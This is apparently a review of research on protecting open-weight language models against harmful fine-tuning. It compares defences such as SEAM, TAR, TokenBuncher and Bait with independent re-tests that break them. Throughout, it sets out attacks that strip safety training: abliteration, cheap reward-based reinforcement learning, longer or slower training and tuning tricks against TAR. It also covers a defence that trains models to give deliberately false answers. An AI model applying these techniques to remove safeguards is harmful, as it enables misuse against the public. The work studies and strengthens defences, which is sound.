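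Their experiments are more encouraging. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, its answers to 80.0% of harmful prompts got the worst possible grade without a defence, compared with 60.0% with TAR and 0% with SDD. On the base model, SDD lowered the rate from 43.3% to 18.1%. With SDD, the chat model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the comparison leaves out the undefended model's score after the same attack, so it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to SDD.

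SDD also makes the published model behave oddly, since it answers harmful questions with irrelevant text instead of refusing. A variant that puts a fixed refusal before the irrelevant text protects about as well, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person still wouldn't respond this way.

### Away from the released weights

All three methods link harmful training to lost ability, but a publisher can't maintain that link after release. SEAM's cosine term makes the two gradients oppose each other at the weights where the developer stops training. Each step the attacker takes changes both gradients, and nothing in the attacker's loss keeps them opposed. Zloczower and colleagues make this objection to every defence they survey.

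In the two-weight example, the harmful loss and the capability loss are both zero at w = 1 and v = 3. Training on the harmful loss alone never reaches that point because it never moves v. But if the attacker minimises the sum of the two losses, w passes 0.5 after 35 steps instead of 14, and the capability loss falls to 0.04. The defence has then delayed the attacker by 21 steps without destroying the model's capability. Harmful fine-tuning of an undefended model easily finds weights that are both harmful and capable, so such weights exist for real models too. SEAM's 500 steps of training change where the attacker starts but can't remove those weights from the space of possible models.

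Reaching them may still be difficult. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that added a loss on harmless instructions, with a weight of up to 0.2. At that weight, the SEAM model scored 9.4% for harmfulness and 44.6% for capability, while the undefended model scored 65.7% and 52.9%. The SEAM model also collapsed when trained very slowly, by the end of 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. So the link seems to extend well beyond the weights at which SEAM created it. Wang and colleagues didn't test larger weights on the harmless loss, and they leave for future work attacks designed to preserve capability. For CTRAP, the objection has proved right in at least one case. Zloczower and colleagues made a protected model harmful by training it for longer, and it kept most of its ability.

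Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 epochs of further training, which raised its capability only from 24.5% to 25.8%. They infer that recovery might take as much compute as training from scratch. But an attacker who kept the original download can start again from that, losing only the fine-tuning run that caused the collapse.

An attacker can also avoid training altogether by using abliteration, a direct edit to the weights that removes the internal direction on which refusals depend. It worked on 98% of prompts with SEAM and 99% without it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attribute the weakness to the assumption behind both SEAM and TAR that harmful behaviour has to be learned through fine-tuning. A pretrained model already has much of the knowledge, and because abliteration uses no gradients,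 it never follows the direction SEAM has made destructive. When Wang and colleagues added training on more varied refusals, its success rate fell to 36%.

### The risk to honest users

A model that breaks under harmful fine-tuning might also break under harmless fine-tuning, but the designers' tests mostly found no such damage. After fine-tuning, SEAM's accuracy was 94.4% on film reviews and 17.3% on mathematics, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the original model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless questions about sensitive subjects raised SEAM's general capability score from 50.8% to 52.4%. CTRAP's average accuracy was within a point of that achieved with ordinary safety training on all three tasks, though it was three points lower for Qwen2-7B on mathematics. SDD's MMLU score rose by two points after training on ordinary conversations.

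A few harmful examples in a customer's data also seem unlikely to ruin a SEAM model. When 20% of the data was harmful, the model's capability was 50.8%, almost the same as before, and its harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. This is good for honest users, but it means the model resisted the attack instead of self-destructing. An attacker who dilutes harmful data can apparently avoid the collapse, and SEAM then has to work as an anchoring defence.

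The legitimate users most at risk of ending up with a useless model are those who train mainly on harmful text, such as a company building a filter for abusive messages or a researcher generating test attacks. Their gradients may look much like an attacker's. The harmless tasks in these papers were reviews, news, mathematics and general instructions, so the results are weak evidence about these users.

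### False answers once refusals are gone

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) aims for a narrower failure. The model keeps its general ability, but once someone removes its refusals, it answers hazardous questions fluently and gets critical details wrong. The attacker can't easily tell which answers to trust, and acting on a wrong one is expensive.

The defence targets abliteration, not fine-tuning. Let A(θ) be the weights after a simulated edit of that kind. The first stage of training minimises the average of

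−log p(d | x ; A(θ)) − log p(r | x ; θ) + 2 × KL penalty

where d is a convincing false answer to a hazardous prompt x, and r is the original model's refusal. The KL penalty keeps the unedited model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. In the second stage, a judge model grades answers sampled from the edited model, and a preference loss makes the fatally flawed ones more likely than the usable ones.

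A control experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the idea that training can tie a behaviour to the edited state. Russinovich trained the model to produce a harmless marker phrase. When training included the simulated edit, the probability of the phrase was 0.5% in the normal model and almost 100% after a real edit. Without the simulated edit, the probability was 78% in the normal model and 0.1% after a real edit.

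Seven of eight models met the paper's criteria for giving false answers. After an edit, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for edited models without the defence. The defence hardly changes StrongREJECT scores, which don't measure whether an answer is right. On StrongREJECT's questions about illegal goods and services, edited copies of Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, but the judge found fatal flaws in 91% of answers with the defence and 32% without it.

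The size of the benefit is uncertain. A human expert confirmed 86% of the judge's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers the judge had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated gain. An attacker can also sometimes get around errors in single answers by combining many answers. In tests of 24 prompts per model, combining 64 answers per prompt recovered a complete, correct procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B.

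Further fine-tuning can also weaken the defence, depending on the training data. On an edited Qwen3-14B, training on harmless data lowered the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but mostly because the answers became vaguer. The share of critical details that were correct stayed at 16%, compared with 52% for the undefended model. Training on hazardous answers from another model raised that share to 38%. Fool's Gold therefore protects best when the attacker has no other source of the information. It also requires that the developer has never published an undefended version of the same model, since an attacker could use that instead.

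Honest users face a different risk here than with SEAM, because confident false answers are harder to notice than gibberish. Many people download copies that someone else has edited to remove refusals, and may not know that these copies give false answers. Even before any edit, the defence made wrong values about five percentage points more common in gpt-oss-20b's harmless laboratory protocols. Some false answers could also be more dangerous than true ones. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' naturally flawed outputs. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and considers how to make false answers reliably safe an unsolved problem.

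## When the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning

Most defences described so far assume that an attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them, so an attacker needs only some prompts and a reward that favours compliance.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt x, the model writes a group of answers, and the reward function gives each answer yᵢ a score rᵢ. GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

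Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training then lowers the average of −Aᵢ log p(yᵢ | x ; θ), which makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages Aᵢ are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

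A provider that screens the training data for harmful answers will find none, because the data contains only prompts, and these may not look alarming either. Microsoft (2026) reports that a single mild prompt, combined with a changed reward, removed the safety training of all 15 language models it tested. The harmful signal is in the reward function, which may run on the customer's computer and send the provider only numbers. However, the provider's servers generate the model's answers, so a provider willing to pay for the computation could check them during training.

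Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, carried out this kind of attack through Tinker for as little as $20. On three sets of harmful prompts, the average harm score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rose from below 6% to between 53% and 79%. The reward depended only on the final answers, but the model's reasoning also changed, from planning to refuse to planning to comply.

Reinforcement learning may also damage the model less than supervised training does. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both ways with similar amounts of computation. The table shows what share of the answers to StrongREJECT's prompts a moderation model flagged, along with accuracy on mathematics and on WMDP questions reworded as openly malicious requests.

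| | Harmful answers | Mathematics | Malicious WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The supervised runs all used answers from one dataset, so some of the lost ability may be due to the quality of those answers. If an attacker had better answers to train on, the model might lose less ability.

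### Refusal terms and KL limits

A provider that runs the training can add the same safety terms as in supervised fine-tuning. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀) − λL_safe(θ)

where E is the average over the customer's prompts and the model's own answers, p_θ₀ is the original model, and L_safe is the refusal-likelihood loss on the provider's harmful prompts. The customer determines r, and the provider determines everything else.

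The provider could instead reward refusals. *CHASE* (2026), a safety-training method, gives a reward of 0 for complying with a harmful prompt and at least 0.55 for refusing. This works while a group contains both kinds of answer, but once every answer complies, they all score 0 and the advantages vanish. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the learning signal fading in safety training as a model's answers grew alike, even if unsafe behaviour remained. The refusal-likelihood loss is probably the better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on what the model happens to write and its gradient is strongest when refusals are rare.

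The KL term is already standard in reinforcement learning, but at its usual strength it gives little protection. If a model could take on any distribution of answers, the best one for a given reward would be

p*(y | x) = p_θ₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time, and the customer's reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With β = 1, the best model for this objective complies 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it complies 99.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded with β at 0.001. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the experiments point the same way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured a success rate of 97% without a KL term, 94% with one in the loss and 87% with one in the reward.

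A larger β would protect better, but it would also limit how well the model learns the customer's task. The provider could avoid some of this effect by measuring KL divergence only on its own harmful prompts, as SafeGrad does in supervised training.

### A budget for harm

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action, and the next state depends only on those two. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the model itself. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget τ:

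maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes this objective from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains one scorer on human judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm. The objective limits the harm in what the model writes, whereas the supervised constraints described earlier limit the loss on fixed safe answers. However, it depends on the harm scorer, which can make mistakes.

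The choice of prompts to average over also matters. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the budget for the average cost is 0.05. If only one in 100 of the customer's prompts is harmful, the model can comply with every harmful prompt and stay within budget. A provider therefore needs to measure the cost on its own set of harmful prompts.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the constraint changes the reward from r to r − λc, so λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. In the example with β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.835 lowers the compliance rate from 99.6% to 5%. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises E[c] under the best policy, so finding the right λ is a one-dimensional search. They use this to choose among a frozen model's answers. A provider training a model usually adjusts the weights and λ together, with the same kind of primal-dual updates as in supervised training. The steps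 on θ raise E[r − λc] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀), and λ rises or falls in proportion to E[c] − τ, but never below zero.

### Why the updates can circle

As in supervised training, the penalty for harmful answers rises only once the model exceeds the limit on them. By the time the model is back within the limit, the penalty may be too high, making the model more cautious than it needs to be. The penalty then falls and the harmful answers return.

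Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at once, with step size α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

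Each round multiplies the squared distance from the balance point by 1 + α². Starting from (1, 0) with α = 0.1, the players circle outwards and are 1.64 away after 100 rounds.

A language model's KL penalty damps changes in the policy, so real training should be less unstable than this. But nothing damps the Lagrange multiplier, and Li and colleagues note that standard methods generally guarantee convergence only for the average over all the steps. A provider deploys the model from the last step, which may be at a bad point in the cycle.

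The optimistic primal-dual method updates the policy and the dual variable in two steps each round. Each first takes a trial step based on the other's previous trial value. Both then return to their values at the start of the round and take the real step, based on the other's new trial value. In the game with x and y, with the same start and step size as before, the players are 0.60 from the balance point after 100 rounds.

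Li and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any distribution of answers, the last iterate converges to the optimum. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of this neighbourhood depends on estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the ideal policy, so the final model could still exceed the budget somewhat. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the original model gives every answer some probability. A provider can satisfy the first two assumptions by setting the budget above the original model's cost and clipping the customer's rewards.

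This guarantee holds only when the provider runs the training. The cost and its multiplier λ are part of the provider's training program and aren't included in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can maximise the reward alone, which is equivalent to fixing λ at zero.

### Testing a reward the provider can't see

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues' own defence, also called Bait, lets a provider test a hidden reward function. Beforehand, the provider trains a second model to give harmful answers. During the customer's run, it replaces six of the 24 answers in a group with answers from this model, without telling the customer which, and computes

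δ = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the model's own answers

If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so that training discourages what the customer's reward would have reinforced. The provider leaves the planted answers out of the training loss.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model to solve arithmetic puzzles on playing cards, and harmful prompts made up 20% of the run. The harm score was 6.8% before training, 28.6% after training without a defence and 6.8% after training with Bait. The model learned the puzzles equally well with and without Bait. Results were weaker on two other tasks with a 1.5-billion-weight model, where Bait lowered the harm scores from 59.4% to 14.5% and from 61.1% to 22.0%, and the defended scores varied widely from run to run.

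At first, the method wrongly flagged about 75% of harmless groups. Before the model has learned the task, its answers and the planted ones all score 0, so δ is zero. These mistakes did little harm because reversing a row of zeros changes nothing.

A customer who knows about Bait can try to recognise the planted answers and mark them down. Huang and colleagues simulated one such strategy, which got up to 30% of harmful groups past the test. But it also marked down the model's own harmful answers, which undermined the harmful training. The harm score stayed near 6% with six planted answers, though it reached 13.7% with only one. Other strategies might work better for the attacker.

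The paper also gives an upper bound on the chance of missing a harmful reward. With six planted answers, a maximum reward of 10 and a gap of 7, roughly what the researchers observed, the bound is 46%. The measured miss rate was below 10%, so the evidence for Bait comes mainly from the experiments, which compare it only with no defence.

Bait increased training time by 3.8% and memory use by 47%. It also requires the provider to control how the model generates answers and updates its weights, so it suits a service like OpenAI's better than Tinker, where customers can write their own loss function.

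### Refusals that give a reward nothing to compare

A publisher can't interfere with the attacker's reward, but it can try to release a model whose answers to harmful prompts all score alike. Cao (2025) calls this reward neutralisation in *Fight Fire with Fire*. Before release, the publisher trains the model with a reward that is highest for short refusals and penalises explanations or technical detail, even in refusals. If an attacker later samples 16 answers and gets 16 bare refusals, any reward for harmful detail will score them about equally, so GRPO will have almost nothing to learn from.

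Cao trained three models this way, using 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The attack then ran GRPO on 20 new prompts per subject. The table gives harm scores from 0 to 10. Before the attack, every model scored 0.3 or less.

| | Undefended, 50 steps | Undefended, 200 steps | Defended, 50 steps | Defended, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
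| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended Qwen model's score was still rising at 200 steps, so a longer attack might have raised it further. The attack also seems to have been crude, since the undefended model's answer in a sample from step 185 is repetitive and barely coherent. Cao did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, or check whether the defended models kept their ordinary abilities.

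Cao's claim that the defence works whatever reward the attacker chooses is too strong. The defence works only if harmful answers are so rare that the attacker never samples one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 still complies. An attacker who samples 16 answers at each of 200 steps has a 96% chance of getting at least one that does. If that answer scores 1 and the other 15 score 0, its advantage is 3.87, because GRPO divides by the small standard deviation of the rewards, so even a rare harmful answer gives the attacker a strong signal.

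### TokenBuncher

TokenBuncher lowers the entropy of the model's responses to harmful prompts, which makes other answers rarer. (TAR does the opposite for hazardous knowledge and is designed to produce high entropy after an attack.) Feng and colleagues, who developed TokenBuncher, prove that the size of the attacker's gradient is at most C√H, where H is the policy's expected entropy and C is a constant. Cutting the entropy to a hundredth therefore cuts this limit to a tenth, whatever the reward.

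Minimising entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts did not carry over well to new ones. After an attack on Qwen2.5-7B, 42.5% of answers were still harmful, compared with 78.6% for the undefended model. TokenBuncher instead uses reinforcement learning before release, with two rewards:

- on harmful prompts, minus the average entropy of the model's answer
- on harmless prompts, minus the KL divergence from the original model

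The first reward doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, so a model that confidently complied would earn it too. The method relies on the model already refusing most harmful prompts, so that lower entropy makes those refusals firmer.

After a warm-up, TokenBuncher alternates these updates with training that injects noise. On harmful prompts, this training teaches the model to give 99% of the probability to the chosen refusal token and to spread the other 1% over the remaining tokens in random proportions. The noise has little effect while the model refuses. It adds an element of self-destruction to the anchoring, because if an attacker moves probability away from the refusal, the noise grows and should turn the answer into nonsense.

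Feng and colleagues tested three models, each with three to eight billion parameters, against four reinforcement learning algorithms. The share of harmful answers never exceeded 2%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when attacked with GRPO. Mathematics performance was measured before the attack.

| | Harmful answers | Malicious WMDP questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.6% | 65.4% | 89.4% |
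| RepNoise | 75.4% | 62.3% | 77.0% |
| SEAM | 71.9% | 53.3% | 36.4% |
| CTRAP | 68.7% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 57.2% | 38.5% | 69.0% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.3% | 8.0% | 87.6% |

The four older methods were built for supervised attacks, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosati's group as showing that such defences often fail against reinforcement learning. But Feng and colleagues ran the four methods at their default settings, and the large drops in mathematics performance suggest that those settings suited this model badly, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

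TokenBuncher also withstood 500 attack steps, larger groups and a reward for raising entropy. Its protection lasted through harmless fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics. It was weaker against harmful requests set in role-play or invented scenarios, where about 14% of answers were harmful after the attack. Adding some of those prompts to the defender's data lowered the rate to 0.5% or less, but a publisher can add only prompts it thinks of before release.

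A more basic weakness is that a low-entropy refusal can block reinforcement learning without blocking supervised training. Reinforcement learning stalls if the model never writes a harmful answer, but supervised training supplies the answer, and its gradient is largest when the model assigns that answer a very low probability. Feng and colleagues tried supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and report that the model lost basic ability as it became more harmful. Adding SEAM's loss made this collapse sharper. They acknowledge that an attacker can still get harmful answers from a degraded model.

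### Online and offline defences compared

None of the papers on Bait, reward neutralisation and TokenBuncher compares an online defence with an offline one. TokenBuncher's percentages are lower than Bait's, but the two papers used different judges and tasks, and Bait's runs were mostly harmless. Feng and colleagues' comparison also leaves out reward neutralisation, and independent tests of either offline method are hard to find.

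All the evidence for these defences comes from fairly small models. Bait's and Cao's tests go up to eight billion weights, and TokenBuncher's go up to 14 billion. In one series of undefended Qwen models, the harm score after an attack fell from 37.1% at two billion weights to 11.2% at eight billion. However, the attack through Tinker worked well on a model with 20 billion weights, so large models are not necessarily safe.

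A provider also decides which training methods to offer. It can put a refusal term in its supervised jobs and a cost budget in its reinforcement learning jobs, so customers can't switch to an unprotected method. Someone with the weights can use either method, or both in turn, without these protections.

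## Tests of hardened weights by other researchers

Most of the evidence for offline defences comes from the people who designed them, and outside tests have been much less favourable. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best result that Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to several hundred training steps. One step can use anything from a few examples to several dozen, so these figures alone don't show how large the gap is.

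### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards noise, and the biology version of TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. They used the designers' published weights and kept mostly to kinds of attack the designers had said the defences could withstand.

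Changing the order of the training examples was enough to overturn some results. RepNoise's original test code used the same order every time, so every run came out the same. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack, so an attacker could break RepNoise by trying again a few times.

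TAR had the same problem. The TAR paper reported that two attacks on the biology version failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%, where guessing would give 25%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original model before TAR.

Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' own training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The RepNoise model then became as harmful as the undefended one.

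They also found a likely reason why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few steps of harmful training, the gradients on TAR's weights are enormous, and the resulting updates seem to wreck the model before it can learn anything, so the attacker's loss shoots up. When they made the early updates smaller, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in every run. TAR's protection is fragile if it depends on this early instability, because an attacker who saw the loss shoot up would probably try smaller updates.

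The way TAR's designers summarised their results also made the defence look stronger. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were fine-tuning runs on the same biology text with different settings. The designers had found that LoRA largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. That would look like a success, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

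### Knowledge that was still there

RepNoise and TAR's biology version are both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that contained none of that information, because such training could not bring it back if it were gone.

After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's accuracy on hazardous biology also largely recovered after training on text that the defence was designed to leave alone. Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be cautious about calling such methods "unlearning". The RepNoise result also suggests that honest users could undo the defence by accident, although it may overstate that risk, because the 100 examples either trained the model to adopt a new, obedient identity or came from a set that earlier work had identified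 as damaging to safety.

In TAR's first release, some of the knowledge was available without any further training. The model did no better than guessing on the standard test, which uses only the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers, accuracy was above 45%.

TAR's designers had meanwhile found biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They removed these texts and released a second version, which no longer had the weakness but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured the problem on 100 such questions using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. The average perplexity of the answers was 3.8 for the original model,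 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the second.

The damage extended well beyond biology, as the table shows.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
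| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR's designers had reported the loss in general knowledge, the smallest of the losses here. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well even if it can no longer write a coherent solution to a problem. TAR also made the model comply more often with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the additional training weakened its original refusals.

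### Searching over settings

Qi and colleagues studied two defences closely, whereas Hossain and colleagues ran a standard set of attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had hardened and released. The nine attacks were six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one that alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in total. They then took the highest StrongREJECT score among the settings that lowered MMLU-Pro by no more than a tenth.

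For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The hardened versions of Llama did little better. CRL, which trains a model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless text, averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. It helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, after which it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Some of that loss came from answers that didn't give the letter the question asked for, but TAR still scored only 0.24 when a judge model graded the content of the answers instead.

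TAR's results depend heavily on the choice of judge. The figures above come from the larger of StrongREJECT's two judges. With the smaller one, TAR's average across the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama. Some of this improvement probably reflects TAR's damage to the model, because StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing answers.

### Seven defences rebuilt

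Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings from each defence's own paper for models of about this size, then repeated the search over attacks.

- Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which trains neurons linked to safety) had average scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
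- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- T-Vaccine and CTRL (which rewrites the training data) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. Even so, their average harmfulness after the attacks was at least 0.70.

The results for CTRL and T-Vaccine are weak evidence about the ideas behind them. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's mix of data, without its rewriting step, gave an even lower MMLU-Pro score of 0.03, so the data or the training settings probably caused CTRL's low score. T-Vaccine's designers had measured ability only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task. They may never have intended the model to work well before that, in which case T-Vaccine would be a poor choice for a publisher.

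Default settings could also have put the other defences at a disadvantage. Hossain and colleagues checked this for Booster and for a version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code. Theirs is the fairest test of these defences. They noted that the designers of several defences had weaker attackers in mind, so the team limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They ran a 40-trial search for the strongest attack within those limits, then looked for the defence settings that best withstood it. Finally, they searched again for attacks on the resulting models.

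The tuned defences worked in several cases. After the weakened attack, undefended copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56 on StrongREJECT, while copies with Booster scored 0.07 and 0.41, respectively. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning the defences also reduced their harm to general ability in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 0.14 to 0.08, which is still more than a sixth of the model's original score.

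A short fine-tuning run with a few harmful examples resembles what a careless but honest developer might do, so a well-tuned defence could prevent some accidents. Qi and colleagues agree that this limited protection is worth having if its designers describe it accurately. This protection does not extend to determined attackers. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or above.

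Hossain and colleagues list two main limits of their work. They tested models that refuse harmful requests, but not models whose developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. They also tested defences only on models with about eight billion weights.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether an attacker can overcome a defence by training for longer, without searching for better settings. They kept the attack fixed and ran it for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, using LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples and no harmless ones. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during training. They applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, and ran the same attacks on an undefended copy of each model.

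The model ended more harmful than it started in all 72 defended runs. That count includes increases as small as 0.022 on StrongREJECT's scale, so the average increase of 0.372 is more informative. The largest was 0.520. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, after roughly as much training as the undefended model needed.

The defences did worst on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. After three epochs, it made almost no difference which defence the developer had used, or whether it had used one at all. (These scores are lower than those of Hossain and colleagues partly because the two groups used different judges and prompts, so they aren't comparable.)

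Some attacks improved the model's general ability while removing its refusals. With Vaccine on Llama-2, the harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose from 0.451 to 0.537. Other attacks reduced general ability. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That 13% drop is slightly more than Hossain and colleagues would allow, though they used a different test. CTRAP's designers intended a drop much closer to total collapse.

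VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, came closest to working. On Zephyr, its harmfulness score did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA lowered Zephyr's capability score by more than a third before any attack, from 0.664 to 0.425, and the score ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Few publishers would accept the initial loss, and it would fail the stability condition for an immunised model.

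VAA also damaged the attacker's model on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing. The attacker did not get a useful model from that run. This damage looks more like self-destruction than the anchoring VAA was designed to produce. An attacker could have stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate, but the model lost capability as harmfulness rose at all three rates.

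Each run in the study used a single random seed, and Qi and colleagues had found that results can vary greatly between seeds. This matters most for apparent successes such as VAA on Zephyr, which a second attempt might have broken. Zloczower and colleagues also say that three epochs is a limited budget, so they can't tell whether VAA would have withstood a longer attack.

Some of the study's choices were also unfavourable to the defences. Zloczower and colleagues adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to harmful requests in general. They tuned four of the defences to balance safety and capability, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the final model from a training run. They tested none of the methods that rely mainly on removing harmful information, such as RepNoise. The capability test had only 600 questions, which they had also used to choose settings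 for four of the defences.

### Training every weight

Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The paper proposes a defence, PATCHER, and compares it with Vaccine, Booster, TAR and ordinary refusal training on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The standard attack ran for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The table gives the average attack success rates over five seeds on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

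| | Harmful data from BeaverTails | From PKU-SafeRLHF | From ToxicDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
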